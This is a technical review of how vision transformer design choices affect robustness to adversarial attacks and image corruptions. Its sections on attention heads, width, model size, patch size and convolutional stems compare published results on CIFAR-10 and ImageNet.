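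In Mao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under PGD nearly doubled when the number of heads rose from one to eight at the same width, even though this change multiplies the worst-case sensitivity bound by between 8 and 23 if the weight norms stay fixed. The norms may have changed during training, and Mao and colleagues did not measure them. But in Wang and Ruan's small CIFAR-10 models, measured sensitivity rose with the number of heads while PGD accuracy improved.

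Mao and colleagues suggest that a suitable number of heads lets the model attend to more aspects of the image without redundancy, and so pick up details that a model with fewer heads would miss. They did not test this explanation separately, and their experiment cannot show whether the number of heads (eight) or the dimension of each head (24) made the difference. Repeating the experiment at a width of 384 would help, because a best model with about eight heads would point to the number of heads, while one with about sixteen would point to their size.

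The main weakness is the attack, because five PGD steps may miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack would find. Head size could affect how often this happens. A smaller head dimension changes the scale of the attention scores, and therefore how strongly softmax concentrates on a few tokens. When softmax gives almost all the weight to one token, its gradient is close to zero, which makes a gradient attack less effective without making the model more robust.

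### Corrupted images and generated images

Two later studies also found that more heads help, but they tested different kinds of perturbation. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of heads while keeping the total number of channels fixed, so more heads meant smaller heads. It tested models on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, snow and blur, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. More heads improved robustness, but clean accuracy eventually fell as the heads got smaller. The best compromise was 32 channels per head, half the standard 64.

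For a width of 192, 32 channels per head gives six heads, close to the eight that did best in the 2021 experiment. The two studies therefore roughly agree that heads somewhat smaller than the standard ones are better for normally trained models. However, Zhou and colleagues did not treat 32 as a firm rule, since the models they went on to publish have 48 to 56 channels per head.

They explain the benefit through clustering. Under some assumptions, they show that an attention update has the same form as one step of a method that compresses noisy tokens into groups while keeping information about the clean ones. Each head then forms its own grouping, and several groupings together can capture different parts of an object. Their derivation assumes Gaussian noise, which has no preferred direction, whereas an attacker chooses the most damaging direction, which may move tokens into the wrong group.

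Robustness to corruption is also an unreliable guide to robustness against attacks, because corruptions, unlike attacks, are not adapted to the model. When Mao and colleagues replaced DeiT-Ti's patch embedding with T2T-ViT's more elaborate one, corruption error fell from 71.1 to 69.6 and FGSM accuracy rose from 22.3 to 25.4 per cent, but PGD accuracy fell from 6.2 to 4.7 per cent. When the number of heads varied, however, robustness to corruption and to PGD changed in the same direction.

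*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used perturbations that do depend on the model. The image generator VQGAN changes the style of a photograph in up to 50 small steps, each chosen to increase the tested model's loss. The process stops if a majority vote of three large pretrained models no longer assigns the image to its original class. No norm limits the size of the change, so the altered images can look clearly different from the originals. The robustness score, FMR, is accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy.

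They trained Swin with four sets of head counts, each giving the number of heads in Swin's four stages. The third column of results below gives the accuracy on altered images, which is the product of the other two columns. All results are in per cent.

| Heads in the four stages | Clean accuracy | FMR | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 80.82 | 64.85 | 52.4 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | 81.98 | 67.48 | 55.3 |
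| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 81.67 | 69.73 | 56.9 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40 | 81.05 | 69.97 | 56.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more heads improve robustness, but the gain levels off at the third setting. Accuracy on the altered images falls slightly at the end, so the small rise in FMR there comes entirely from lower clean accuracy.

Measurement error could account for much of the remaining trend. In the study's main comparison, a Swin with the third set of head counts and the same clean accuracy, 81.67 per cent, has an FMR of 67.26 instead of 69.73. If this is the same model, repeating the evaluation changed its score by about 2.5 points, more than the difference between the second and third settings.

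Zhang and colleagues also do not give the models' widths or head dimensions, so it is unclear what the experiment held constant. All four models have 88 million parameters, like the standard Swin-B, whose first stage has a width of 128. But 128 is not divisible by 3 or 5, so the models with 3 and 5 heads in the first stage must have had a different width or broken the usual convention for head size.

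They also point out that Swin has the most heads and the highest FMR of the transformers they compared. Among the other models, however, more heads do not go with a higher FMR. ViT and DeiT both have 12 heads per block and have FMRs of 48.02 and 52.41, while Visformer has six and an FMR of 57.22. These models also differ in many other ways, including where they use convolutions.

FMR is not a substitute for a standard attack either. Adversarial training with PGD raised the FMR of a CIFAR-10 ResNet only from 57.79 to 66.18, with each model tested on images generated against it. Under an l-infinity attack at the usual perturbation budget, the same kind of training raises accuracy from almost zero to roughly 50%.

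### Which heads a trained model relies on

Removing heads from a finished model reduces H without changing d_h or D, so it could separate the effect of the number of heads from that of their size, which change together when a fixed width is split. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), a visual analysis, removed heads in this way on unattacked images and found large differences between them. Two heads in the first block strongly affected the model's predictions. One head in the second block makes every patch attend to the patch above it, and removing that head clearly changed the block's output but barely changed the predictions.

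A model's predictions can therefore depend on fewer heads than the model has. A head with little influence on clean predictions could still matter under attack, since an attacker may be able to use it to pass a perturbation to later layers. Removing heads after training also differs from training with fewer heads, because the remaining heads have not been trained to replace the removed ones.

Adversarial training seems to make attention heads differ more in what they attend to. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares the six heads in the last block of a normally trained DeiT-S with those of one adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks at 4/255. In the normally trained model, most of the class token's attention maps were sparse and similar to one another. In the adversarially trained model, different heads responded to different objects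 and parts of the image. If this holds in general, adversarially trained models may lose more from having too few heads than the normally trained DeiT-Ti did. However, the comparison used attention maps for example images and did not vary the number of heads.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) presents another way to change the role of attention during adversarial training. It randomly blocks the gradients that flow back through whole attention modules, without changing the forward computation, and randomly masks part of the perturbation. Since the method blocks all heads in a module together and leaves their number and size unchanged, the results Gopal and colleagues report for it concern the training procedure, not the choice of H or d_h.

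## Do wider and larger vision transformers resist attacks better?

Among the standard models, ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B provide the closest test of width because they differ only in width and in the number of attention heads, which increases with width. Models larger than ViT-B are also deeper, so comparisons with them show only the effect of total size.

The theory gives no reason to expect wider models to be more robust, since the bounds on the robust generalisation gap and attention sensitivity both grow with width when weight norms are fixed. A wider model can still do better under attack if it fits the attacked training images well enough.

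### Normally trained models

Early work on size and robustness used models trained only on ordinary images. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) found that vision transformers with enough pre-training data were at least as robust as comparable ResNets to a broad range of perturbations. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* points out that the advantage over convolutional networks under attack appeared at extremely small budgets, such as 0.001. At the standard budget of 4/255, normally trained models of every size score about zero.

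Larger vision transformers do seem to handle corrupted photographs better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ViT-B had an average error rate of 26.9 per cent on ImageNet-C, and the larger ViT-L had 23.5 per cent. Both models used 32-pixel patches and 384-pixel images, and both were trained on ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21k. But training mattered more than size. A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches had an error rate of 25.1 per cent after training on the same two datasets, and 35.5 per cent after training on ImageNet alone with DINO, a method that learns without labels.

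### Width at a fixed depth

The most useful series of adversarially trained models comes from Singh and colleagues, who added a medium size, ViT-M, with a width of 512. They trained all three sizes on ImageNet for 50 epochs against two-step l-infinity attacks at 4/255. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75 for the three norms. The models in the lower half of the table replace the patch-embedding matrix with a few small convolutions.

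| Model | Width | Parameters | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 384 | 22.1M | 65.2 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| ViT-M | 512 | 38.8M | 71.7 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 29.2 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 86.6M | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutional input | 384 | 22.8M | 69.9 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 25.9 |
| ViT-M, convolutional input | 512 | 39.5M | 72.4 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B, convolutional input | 768 | 87.1M | 74.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 31.2 |

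Accuracy rises with width in every column. Under the l-infinity attack, doubling the width from ViT-S to ViT-B adds 10.8 points with ordinary patches and 8.6 with convolutional inputs. With 5,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so these gains are too large to be explained by sampling error.

The gains between sizes are oddly uneven, though. With ordinary patches, ViT-M is a third wider than ViT-S and scores 8 points higher, while ViT-B is 50% wider than ViT-M but scores less than 3 points higher. The three models started from different normally trained weights: ViT-S used the original DeiT weights, ViT-M used weights from DeiT-3, a later version with a different training method, and ViT-B used a third set. Part of ViT-M's gain over ViT-S may come from this difference in starting weights.

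The smaller model also catches up slightly with longer training. With convolutional inputs, ViT-S reached 48.1 per cent after 300 epochs and ViT-B reached 54.7 per cent after 250. ViT-B's lead fell from 8.6 points at 50 epochs to 6.6, so nearly a quarter of its early advantage may have come from learning faster.

Debenedetti and colleagues obtained a similar series with XCiT. Their small, medium and large models have 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, roughly what widths of 384, 512 and 768 would give at the same depth. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.78 to 45.24 to 47.60 per cent. However, the large model passed the medium one only after they switched to two-step attacks in training, so the apparent benefit of the greater width depended on that setting.

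Swin allows two more comparisons, since the standard Swin-S, Swin-B and Swin-L all have 24 blocks and differ in width and head count. Debenedetti and colleagues cite 46.76 per cent for a Swin-S and 47.42 for a Swin-B, both from the EasyRobust library, so a third more width adds only 0.7 points. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists 56.2 per cent for a Swin-B and 59.6 for a Swin-L, both from another group. Here 50 per cent more width adds 3.4 points, although the survey does not give the number of training epochs for Swin-L.

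The gains from width are smaller on smaller datasets. The table below uses results from *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023) for ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, both trained with TRADES.

| Dataset | Clean, ViT-S → ViT-B | AutoAttack, ViT-S → ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 → 85.3 | 47.8 → 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 → 65.7 | 25.7 → 30.0 |
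| Tiny-ImageNet | 72.9 → 73.2 | 36.0 → 39.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rises by about 3 points while clean accuracy hardly changes, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain.

Results for the step from ViT-Ti to ViT-S are less consistent. In Gopal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ViT-S beat DeiT-Ti by 3 points with one training method and tied with it using another. In the SpecFormer experiments, the plain DeiT-Ti beat the plain ViT-S on both CIFAR datasets but did clearly worse on Imagenette. Each CIFAR dataset has only 50,000 training images, which may be too few for a wider model to benefit much from its extra capacity.

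### From Base to Large with generated images

If a shortage of data holds larger models back, extra training images should help them more than smaller ones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Their models, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, split each 32×32-pixel image into 256 tokens using 2×2-pixel patches. They trained both models with TRADES and a ten-step attack, and tested them with AutoAttack.

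| Model | Parameters | Epochs | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 71.31 | 85.40 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 72.17 | 85.67 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 72.52 | 85.86 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 6,000 | – | 86.06 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 74.97 | – |

At 2,000 epochs, the larger model is 0.9 points better under the l-infinity attack and 0.3 points better under the l2 attack. These gains are small for 3.5 times as many parameters, and there is no figure for how much results vary between training runs.

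Training the smaller model for longer worked better than switching to the larger one, up to the computing time that ViT-L/2 needs for 2,000 epochs. On the same hardware, ViT-B/2 completed 10.34 training steps per second and ViT-L/2 completed 3.18, so training ViT-L/2 for 2,000 epochs takes as long as training ViT-B/2 for about 6,500. ViT-B/2 was already more accurate under both attacks at 6,000 epochs than ViT-L/2 was at 2,000.

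The best result, 74.97 per cent (74.94 in the paper's full results table), came from training the larger model for five times the original number of epochs. Wu and colleagues did not train ViT-B/2 for 10,000 epochs, so it is unclear how much of the last 2.5 points comes from size rather than longer training.

Adding generated images improved robustness much more than increasing model size. In a separate test with 1,000 epochs of training, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85 per cent under 40-step PGD with real images alone and 73.77 per cent when nine tenths of the training images were generated. The gain of about 17 points is roughly twenty times the gain from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to less overfitting, which would mean a smaller gap between training and test robustness, but they report accuracy only on test images.

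The generated images also let transformers overtake WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had long led on CIFAR-10. With the same generated data and 2,000 epochs of training, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31 per cent, compared with 70.69 per cent for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal, at 42.74 and 42.67 per cent.

According to Wu and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues had taken first place by July 2024 in the CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It scored 73.71 per cent after training for 10,000 epochs with 300 million generated images. ViT-L/2 later scored 1.3 points more with fewer, lower-quality generated images. Transformers already led RobustBench's ImageNet ranking.

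### A billion parameters and a billion images

The largest experiment on ImageNet scaled up both the model and the dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

Web images come with captions rather than class labels, so the training uses the captions as targets. A fixed text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, turns each caption into a vector. The transformer learns to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. The attacker changes the image to make this matching fail.

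To reduce the computation that training needs, Wang and colleagues train first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. They tested this on ViT-B/16 using only ImageNet. Training at full size throughout gave 54.5 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255. Pre-training on images with half the side length gave 52.5 per cent with about a quarter of the computation. Without the final full-size stage, accuracy was only 39.3 per cent.

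ViT-g reached 71.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Training used only l-infinity attacks, yet the records for l2 and l1 attacks also rose, by 14.2 and 12.9 points.

This record does not isolate the effect of model size. The previous best figure matches the survey's figure for Swin-L, which has 197 million parameters. ViT-g has five times as many parameters, a different architecture, and a training set about a thousand times the size of ImageNet. The code page from Wang and colleagues also lists a final training stage with images 336 pixels wide, larger than the usual 224.

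A closer comparison suggests that the benefit of size is levelling off. *Adversarial Training* lists a ViT-H/14 from the same project at 69.8 per cent, 1.2 points below ViT-g. It gives that model 304 million parameters, which is the size of ViT-L and half that of a standard ViT-H. ViT-g has about 3.3 times as many parameters if that count is right, or about 1.6 times as many if the model is a standard ViT-H.

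### How much training changes the same model

Published models of different sizes usually differ in training too, and training can affect robustness as much as size does. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, three versions of ViT-B with ordinary patches scored 43.0, 50.0 and 53.5 per cent under the same attack. The best and worst differ by 10.5 points, almost exactly the gain from doubling the width from ViT-S to ViT-B in their own series. Their best ViT-S scored 44.0 per cent, higher than the weakest ViT-B.

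The table shows how individual training choices changed robust accuracy. The ImageNet results are from Singh and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 results are from Wu and colleagues. The last row shows accuracy under PGD, and the other rows show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change | Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from normally trained instead of random weights | ViT-S | ImageNet | 31.8 | 39.1 |
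| 50 → 300 epochs | ViT-S | ImageNet | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Weight decay 0.05 → 0.5 | ViT-S, convolutional input | ImageNet | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| 2,000 → 6,000 epochs | ViT-B/2 | CIFAR-10 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Real images only → nine tenths generated | ViT-B/2 | CIFAR-10 | 56.9 | 73.8 |

Training every size the same way would remove these differences, but the comparison still wouldn't be entirely fair, because the best settings can depend on the model. The large XCiT needed a stronger training attack than the medium one. The best weight decay also depends on the rest of the training. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for XCiT with light augmentation, but the same value lowered the score of the ViT-S in the table by almost 7 points with heavy augmentation.

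Heavy augmentation can stop adversarial training from working. *RobustART* (2021) reports that standard PGD training of ViT-B/16 did not converge with the augmentation that vision transformers normally use, although a gentler form of adversarial training, with a budget of only 0.5/255, did. Another group later trained a ViT-B, the model with 53.5 per cent, successfully with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs. Singh and colleagues suggest that the long schedule helped because it let the learning rate rise more gradually at the start. They avoided the problem by starting from normally trained weights, which made heavy augmentation usable even for ViT-S.

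Optimiser settings matter when comparing model sizes, because a larger model may do worse than a smaller one due to an unstable training run rather than its size. With SGD, a basic optimiser that works well for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.35 per cent with a newer optimiser called Lion. Wu and colleagues give no robust accuracy for the SGD run. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length before the optimiser uses it, can also determine whether a run succeeds, since without it one unusually large gradient may undo much of the training.

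### Do wider networks become less stable?

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Boxi Wu, Jinghui Chen and colleagues, 2021), a study of WideResNets, suggests that regularisation strength should also change with width. It separates robustness into natural accuracy and perturbation stability. An image counts as stable if the attack does not change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. The network is robust on an image only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

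"Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?" found that wider networks had higher natural accuracy but lower stability when the regularisation strength stayed the same. In TRADES, this strength is the weight β of the penalty term. If β stays at the value that suits a narrow network, a wider network can be less robust overall. The paper therefore proposes increasing the penalty with the width.

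The vision transformers in the series above do not show this loss of stability. A rough check is to divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This share rises from 60 to 68 per cent between ViT-S and ViT-B in Singh and colleagues' series with ordinary patches, from 58 to 65 per cent between the small and large XCiT, and from 56 to 60 per cent in the TRADES pair on CIFAR-10. The check leaves out images that the model misclassifies both before and after the attack, so it does not measure exactly the same stability as the WideResNet study.

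The penalty may also matter less for transformers. When Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 for ViT-B/2, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69 and 71.31 per cent. The best value was 3, whereas earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues used 3 for their main CIFAR-10 models and varied β only for ViT-B/2, so ViT-L/2 might do better with a different value. If so, their comparison at 2,000 epochs would understate the benefit of size.

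### Size in mixed sets of models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* provides the broadest comparison that tunes the training settings separately for each configuration. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained models with 5 to 90 million parameters on six small datasets. Its scores combine accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks.

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the large models clearly outperformed the medium and small ones. Hyperparameter tuning did not favour the large models, because every model had the same compute budget and larger models could complete fewer trials within it. But the size classes contain different architectures, and among the large models, attention-based ones did worse on average than convolutional and hybrid ones. The best model overall was a ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional.

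The benefit of size also depended on the pretrained weights. From the medium to the large class, the score rose by 43 per cent for models with ordinary supervised pre-training but by only 12 per cent for models with adversarial pre-training (both relative to the average of the two classes). The guide attributes the smaller rise to the high scores that medium models already reach with adversarial pre-training. Experiments that start from normally trained weights may therefore show a larger effect of size than those that start from adversarially trained weights.

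The advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training grew with model size. This seems to fit the finding that wider networks need a stronger penalty for unstable predictions. For attention-based models as a group, however, the two methods performed about equally well.

Size is a much poorer guide to robustness when the training differs from model to model. Singh and colleagues compare 36 ImageNet models from several groups, including transformers and convolutional networks. The median accuracy under l-infinity attacks is 44.1 per cent for models below 30 million parameters and 53.9 per cent for those above 80 million. Accuracies vary by 17 points among the small models and 13 among the large, which is more than the difference between the medians. Their best small model, a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters, scores 50.2 per cent and beats five of the 14 large ones.

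### Three thousand transformers under distribution shift

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo et al., NeurIPS 2024) benchmarks 3,000 transformer architectures that vary in width, depth, head count and MLP ratio, a range that comparisons of the standard sizes cannot cover. It measures accuracy under distribution shift, when test images differ systematically from the training images. Greater width generally improved this accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary test images often predicted it poorly.

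None of these measurements involves an attacker who adapts the perturbation to the model. Mao and colleagues' test of a more elaborate patch embedding suggests that a design that handles shifted images well may still be easy to attack. The benchmark makes it plausible that greater width improves robustness more generally, but the evidence that it helps against attacks comes from the much smaller series of adversarially trained models.

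## What do patch size and the remaining design parameters do?

Patch size is easier to test on its own than depth, width or head count because it hardly changes the size of the model. Halving the side of the patches quadruples the number of tokens but changes the size of only two sets of weights, the patch matrix and the position vectors. For 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images and a width of 384, these two sets contain about 80,000 weights with 8-pixel patches, 43,000 with 4-pixel patches and 103,000 with 2-pixel patches, in a model with around ten million weights. Smaller patches do require more computation. Most of it grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the part for attention scores grows with the square of that number.

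The clean generalisation bounds barely depend on the token count, while the upper limit on attention's sensitivity doubles each time the patch side halves. Theory therefore suggests that smaller patches either make little difference or reduce robustness.

### Three patch sizes on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues varied the patch size of two transformers from their comparison of 20 architectures and trained all versions with the same l-infinity adversarial training. The attack budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity, 1.5 for l2 and 40 for l1. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For PVTv2, the token count is for the first stage.

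| Model | Patch size | Tokens | Clean | AutoAttack, l-infinity | PGD, l2 | PGD, l1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 8 | 16 | 72.39 | 35.04 | 32.74 | 42.61 | 30.72 |
| ViT | 4 | 64 | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| ViT | 2 | 256 | 77.37 | 37.95 | 25.36 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| PVTv2 | 4 | 64 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2 | 2 | 256 | 83.80 | 44.04 | 32.49 | 39.63 | 31.16 |
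| PVTv2 | 1 | 1,024 | 87.50 | 46.58 | 23.47 | 24.76 | 21.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that smaller patches improve clean accuracy and accuracy under the l-infinity attack used in training, but reduce accuracy under the other two attacks. However, only PVTv2 improves in clean and l-infinity accuracy with every reduction in patch size. ViT stops improving at 4-pixel patches.

Most of the l-infinity gain also reflects higher clean accuracy. ViT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 48 to 49 per cent of its clean accuracy at all three patch sizes, and for PVTv2 the share rises only from 50 to 53 per cent as patches shrink. Under the l1 attack, the share falls from 59 to 39 per cent for ViT and from 61 to 28 per cent for PVTv2. Smaller patches therefore add little l-infinity robustness beyond the gain in clean accuracy, but they substantially reduce robustness to l1 and l2 attacks.

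Each row comes from one training run, so the 1.5-point drop in ViT's worst-case accuracy between 8-pixel and 4-pixel patches is weak evidence. The drops of 5.5 points for ViT and 10 points for PVTv2 at the smallest patch sizes are much harder to attribute to chance.

In PVTv2, patch size also determines how many tokens the later stages receive. The standard design halves the token grid's height and width at each of three later stages. With 4-pixel patches, a CIFAR-10 image starts as an 8 × 8 grid and ends as a single token, so attention in the last stage has no other tokens to combine. With 1-pixel patches, the last stage has 16 tokens. This difference may explain much of the 11.5-point rise in clean accuracy.

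### Locality and other explanations

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy under l1 and l2 attacks to locality. They argue that with smaller patches, each pixel interacts with closer pixels, so the transformer behaves more like a convolutional network. It would then fit the texture of the adversarial examples it trains on and be less robust to other kinds. They point to Swin, whose attention windows make it more local than ViT. Swin is more accurate than ViT under l-infinity attacks but less accurate under l1 and l2 attacks.

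The explanation is plausible for Swin but less so for ViT, because every token in a ViT can attend to the whole image whatever the patch size. A ViT with small patches could still learn to attend mainly to nearby tokens, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how far its attention reaches.

The attack budgets suggest another explanation, which none of these studies tested. An l-infinity attack can change a patch by the same maximum proportion whatever the patch size, but an l2 attack can concentrate its whole budget on one patch, which changes a small patch proportionally more. If typical colour values are about half the full scale, an l2 budget of 1.5 can change an 8-pixel patch by 22 per cent of its l2 norm, a 4-pixel patch by 43 per cent and a 2-pixel patch by 87 per cent. The l1 budget of 40 can overwrite three whole 2-pixel patches, which have 12 values each, but not one 8-pixel patch,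 which has 192. Small patches may let an attacker control individual tokens, and attention could spread their influence across the image.

An experiment with a different kind of attack gives this idea mixed support. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein let an attacker replace one 16 × 16 square of an ImageNet photograph with any pixels. When the square exactly covered one of the 196 tokens, the accuracy of an adversarially trained DeiT-S fell from 66.4 to 24.7 per cent. When it covered a quarter of each of four tokens, accuracy fell slightly more, to 22.5 per cent. ResNet-50, which has no tokens, fell to 15.3 per cent with squares in the same positions as in the single-token test. These results show that control over a small area can greatly reduce accuracy, but they do not show that it matters whether the area is a whole token.

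### More tokens from larger images

Enlarging the image also adds tokens without changing the model's weight matrices. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained models on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, then tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels. They did no further training and only interpolated the position vectors to fit the new grid.

A fixed l-infinity budget gives the attacker more power on a larger image, because there are more pixels to change. All the models were nevertheless most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. Under AutoAttack, ViT-S with ordinary patches gained only 0.2 points at 256 pixels (256 tokens instead of 196). With a convolutional input, ViT-S gained 1.2 points at 288 pixels (324 tokens) and ViT-B gained 1.1 points at 256 pixels. These figures slightly overstate the gains because Singh and colleagues picked each model's best resolution after seeing its robustness.

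At a larger budget of 8/255, however, going from 224 to 320 pixels reduced ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Larger images contain more detail as well as more tokens, so this experiment cannot separate their effects, but it still shows that a moderate increase in the token count need not reduce l-infinity robustness.

### Replacing the patch matrix with convolutions

The stem is the part of the network that turns pixels into tokens. In a standard vision transformer, it is the patch matrix, also called a patch stem. Singh and colleagues use a convolutional stem for ViT with four successive convolutions, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU. Each convolution halves the side of the grid, so a 224-pixel image still becomes a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. If the filters are 3 × 3, as in the version for ConvNeXt, each token depends on a 31 × 31 pixel area that overlaps its neighbours'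 areas.

The next table shows how this stem changed the robust accuracy of ViT-S on ImageNet under four training schemes. Each row after the first adds one change to the row above. The figures are percentages, with the patch stem first.

| Adversarial training | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 31.8 → 34.4 | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 |
| From normally trained weights | 39.1 → 44.3 | 34.5 → 47.1 | 12.6 → 23.2 |
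| With heavy augmentation | 39.2 → 44.0 | 37.3 → 47.1 | 16.2 → 25.9 |
| For 300 epochs | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |

The convolutional stem helps in all 12 comparisons, but the gains are about two to three times as large when training starts from normally trained weights. Part of that difference may come from extra training. No pretrained models with a convolutional stem existed, so Singh and colleagues added a randomly initialized stem to an existing model and trained it normally for another 100 epochs. The models with a patch stem did not get these extra epochs. In the first row, which avoids this problem, the stem adds 2.6 points under l-infinity attacks, 3.7 under l2 and 5.3 under l1.

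Training also strongly affects how well a plain ViT-S's robustness transfers to other norms. Singh and colleagues list two ViT-S models trained by other groups, with l1 accuracies of 10.5 and 21.8 per cent. The better one beats their own ViT-S with a patch stem by almost 7 points, which makes the convolutional stem's 11.6-point gain after 300 epochs seem less exceptional.

The stem improves transfer less in larger models. Under l2 attacks, it adds 1.5 points to ViT-M and 2.2 to ViT-B after 50 epochs, compared with 9.8 for ViT-S. Under l1 attacks, it subtracts 1.1 points from ViT-M and 1.9 from ViT-B. Under l-infinity attacks, it still adds 1.6 points to ViT-M and 2.6 to ViT-B.

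Like Isotropic ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-T has no attention but still benefits from a convolutional stem. With training from random weights, replacing its 4-pixel patch stem with two small convolutions raised l2 accuracy from 28.9 to 40.2 per cent and l1 accuracy from 8.8 to 18.6, but l-infinity accuracy by only half a point. Singh and colleagues also replaced InternImage's usual convolutional stem with a patch stem. The network kept its l-infinity robustness but became less robust to l1 and l2 attacks. They leave open why the stem affects transfer so much.

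These results count against a simple version of the locality explanation, because in them small convolutions, a standard way to make a network more local, usually improve robustness to unfamiliar norms.

In *RBFormer*, Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) found a similar l-infinity benefit on CIFAR-10. When they placed convolutions before the usual embedding of an adversarially trained ViT, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 51.45 to 53.69 per cent. A version with feed-forward layers in place of attention improved from 43.10 to 48.99 per cent. They did not test other norms.

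### Why patches help a ResNet

Croce and Hein's results at first seem to be the opposite of Singh and colleagues'. They changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt, giving each version 16 epochs of one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. Replacing ResNet's convolutional stem with a patch stem more than doubled accuracy under l2 attacks, from 16.7 to 35.4 per cent. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks went from 28.1 to 27.4 per cent, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

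The two results are compatible because they involve different convolutional stems. The original ResNet-50 stem is a single 7 × 7 convolution followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The stem for ViT is a stack of small convolutions without max pooling. For transfer to l2 attacks, the patch stem beats ResNet's stem, and the stack of small convolutions usually beats the patch stem. Whether a stem uses convolutions therefore doesn't reliably predict its robustness.

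Croce and Hein conjecture that a patch stem helps because it processes small groups of values separately, which reduces the input dimension. The l2 norm of a perturbation to d values is at most √d times its l-infinity norm. This factor is 388 for a whole 224×224-pixel image but only 6.9 for a 4×4-pixel patch, which has 48 values. l-infinity and l2 attacks are therefore more similar within a patch than across the whole image, so training against one should protect better against the other.

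By the same reasoning, smaller patches should make robustness transfer better between norms, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments they made it transfer worse. The conjecture also does not explain why robustness transfers better in ViT-S with overlapping convolutions than with separate patches. A simpler possibility is that part of ResNet's gain came from removing max pooling, but Croce and Hein did not test that change separately.

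### Random noise and patch size

More models have been tested on random noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.44 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which gives it an l2 length of about 78 to 171 before clipping, compared with the usual l2 attack budget of 2. Models can withstand a change this large only because its direction is random.

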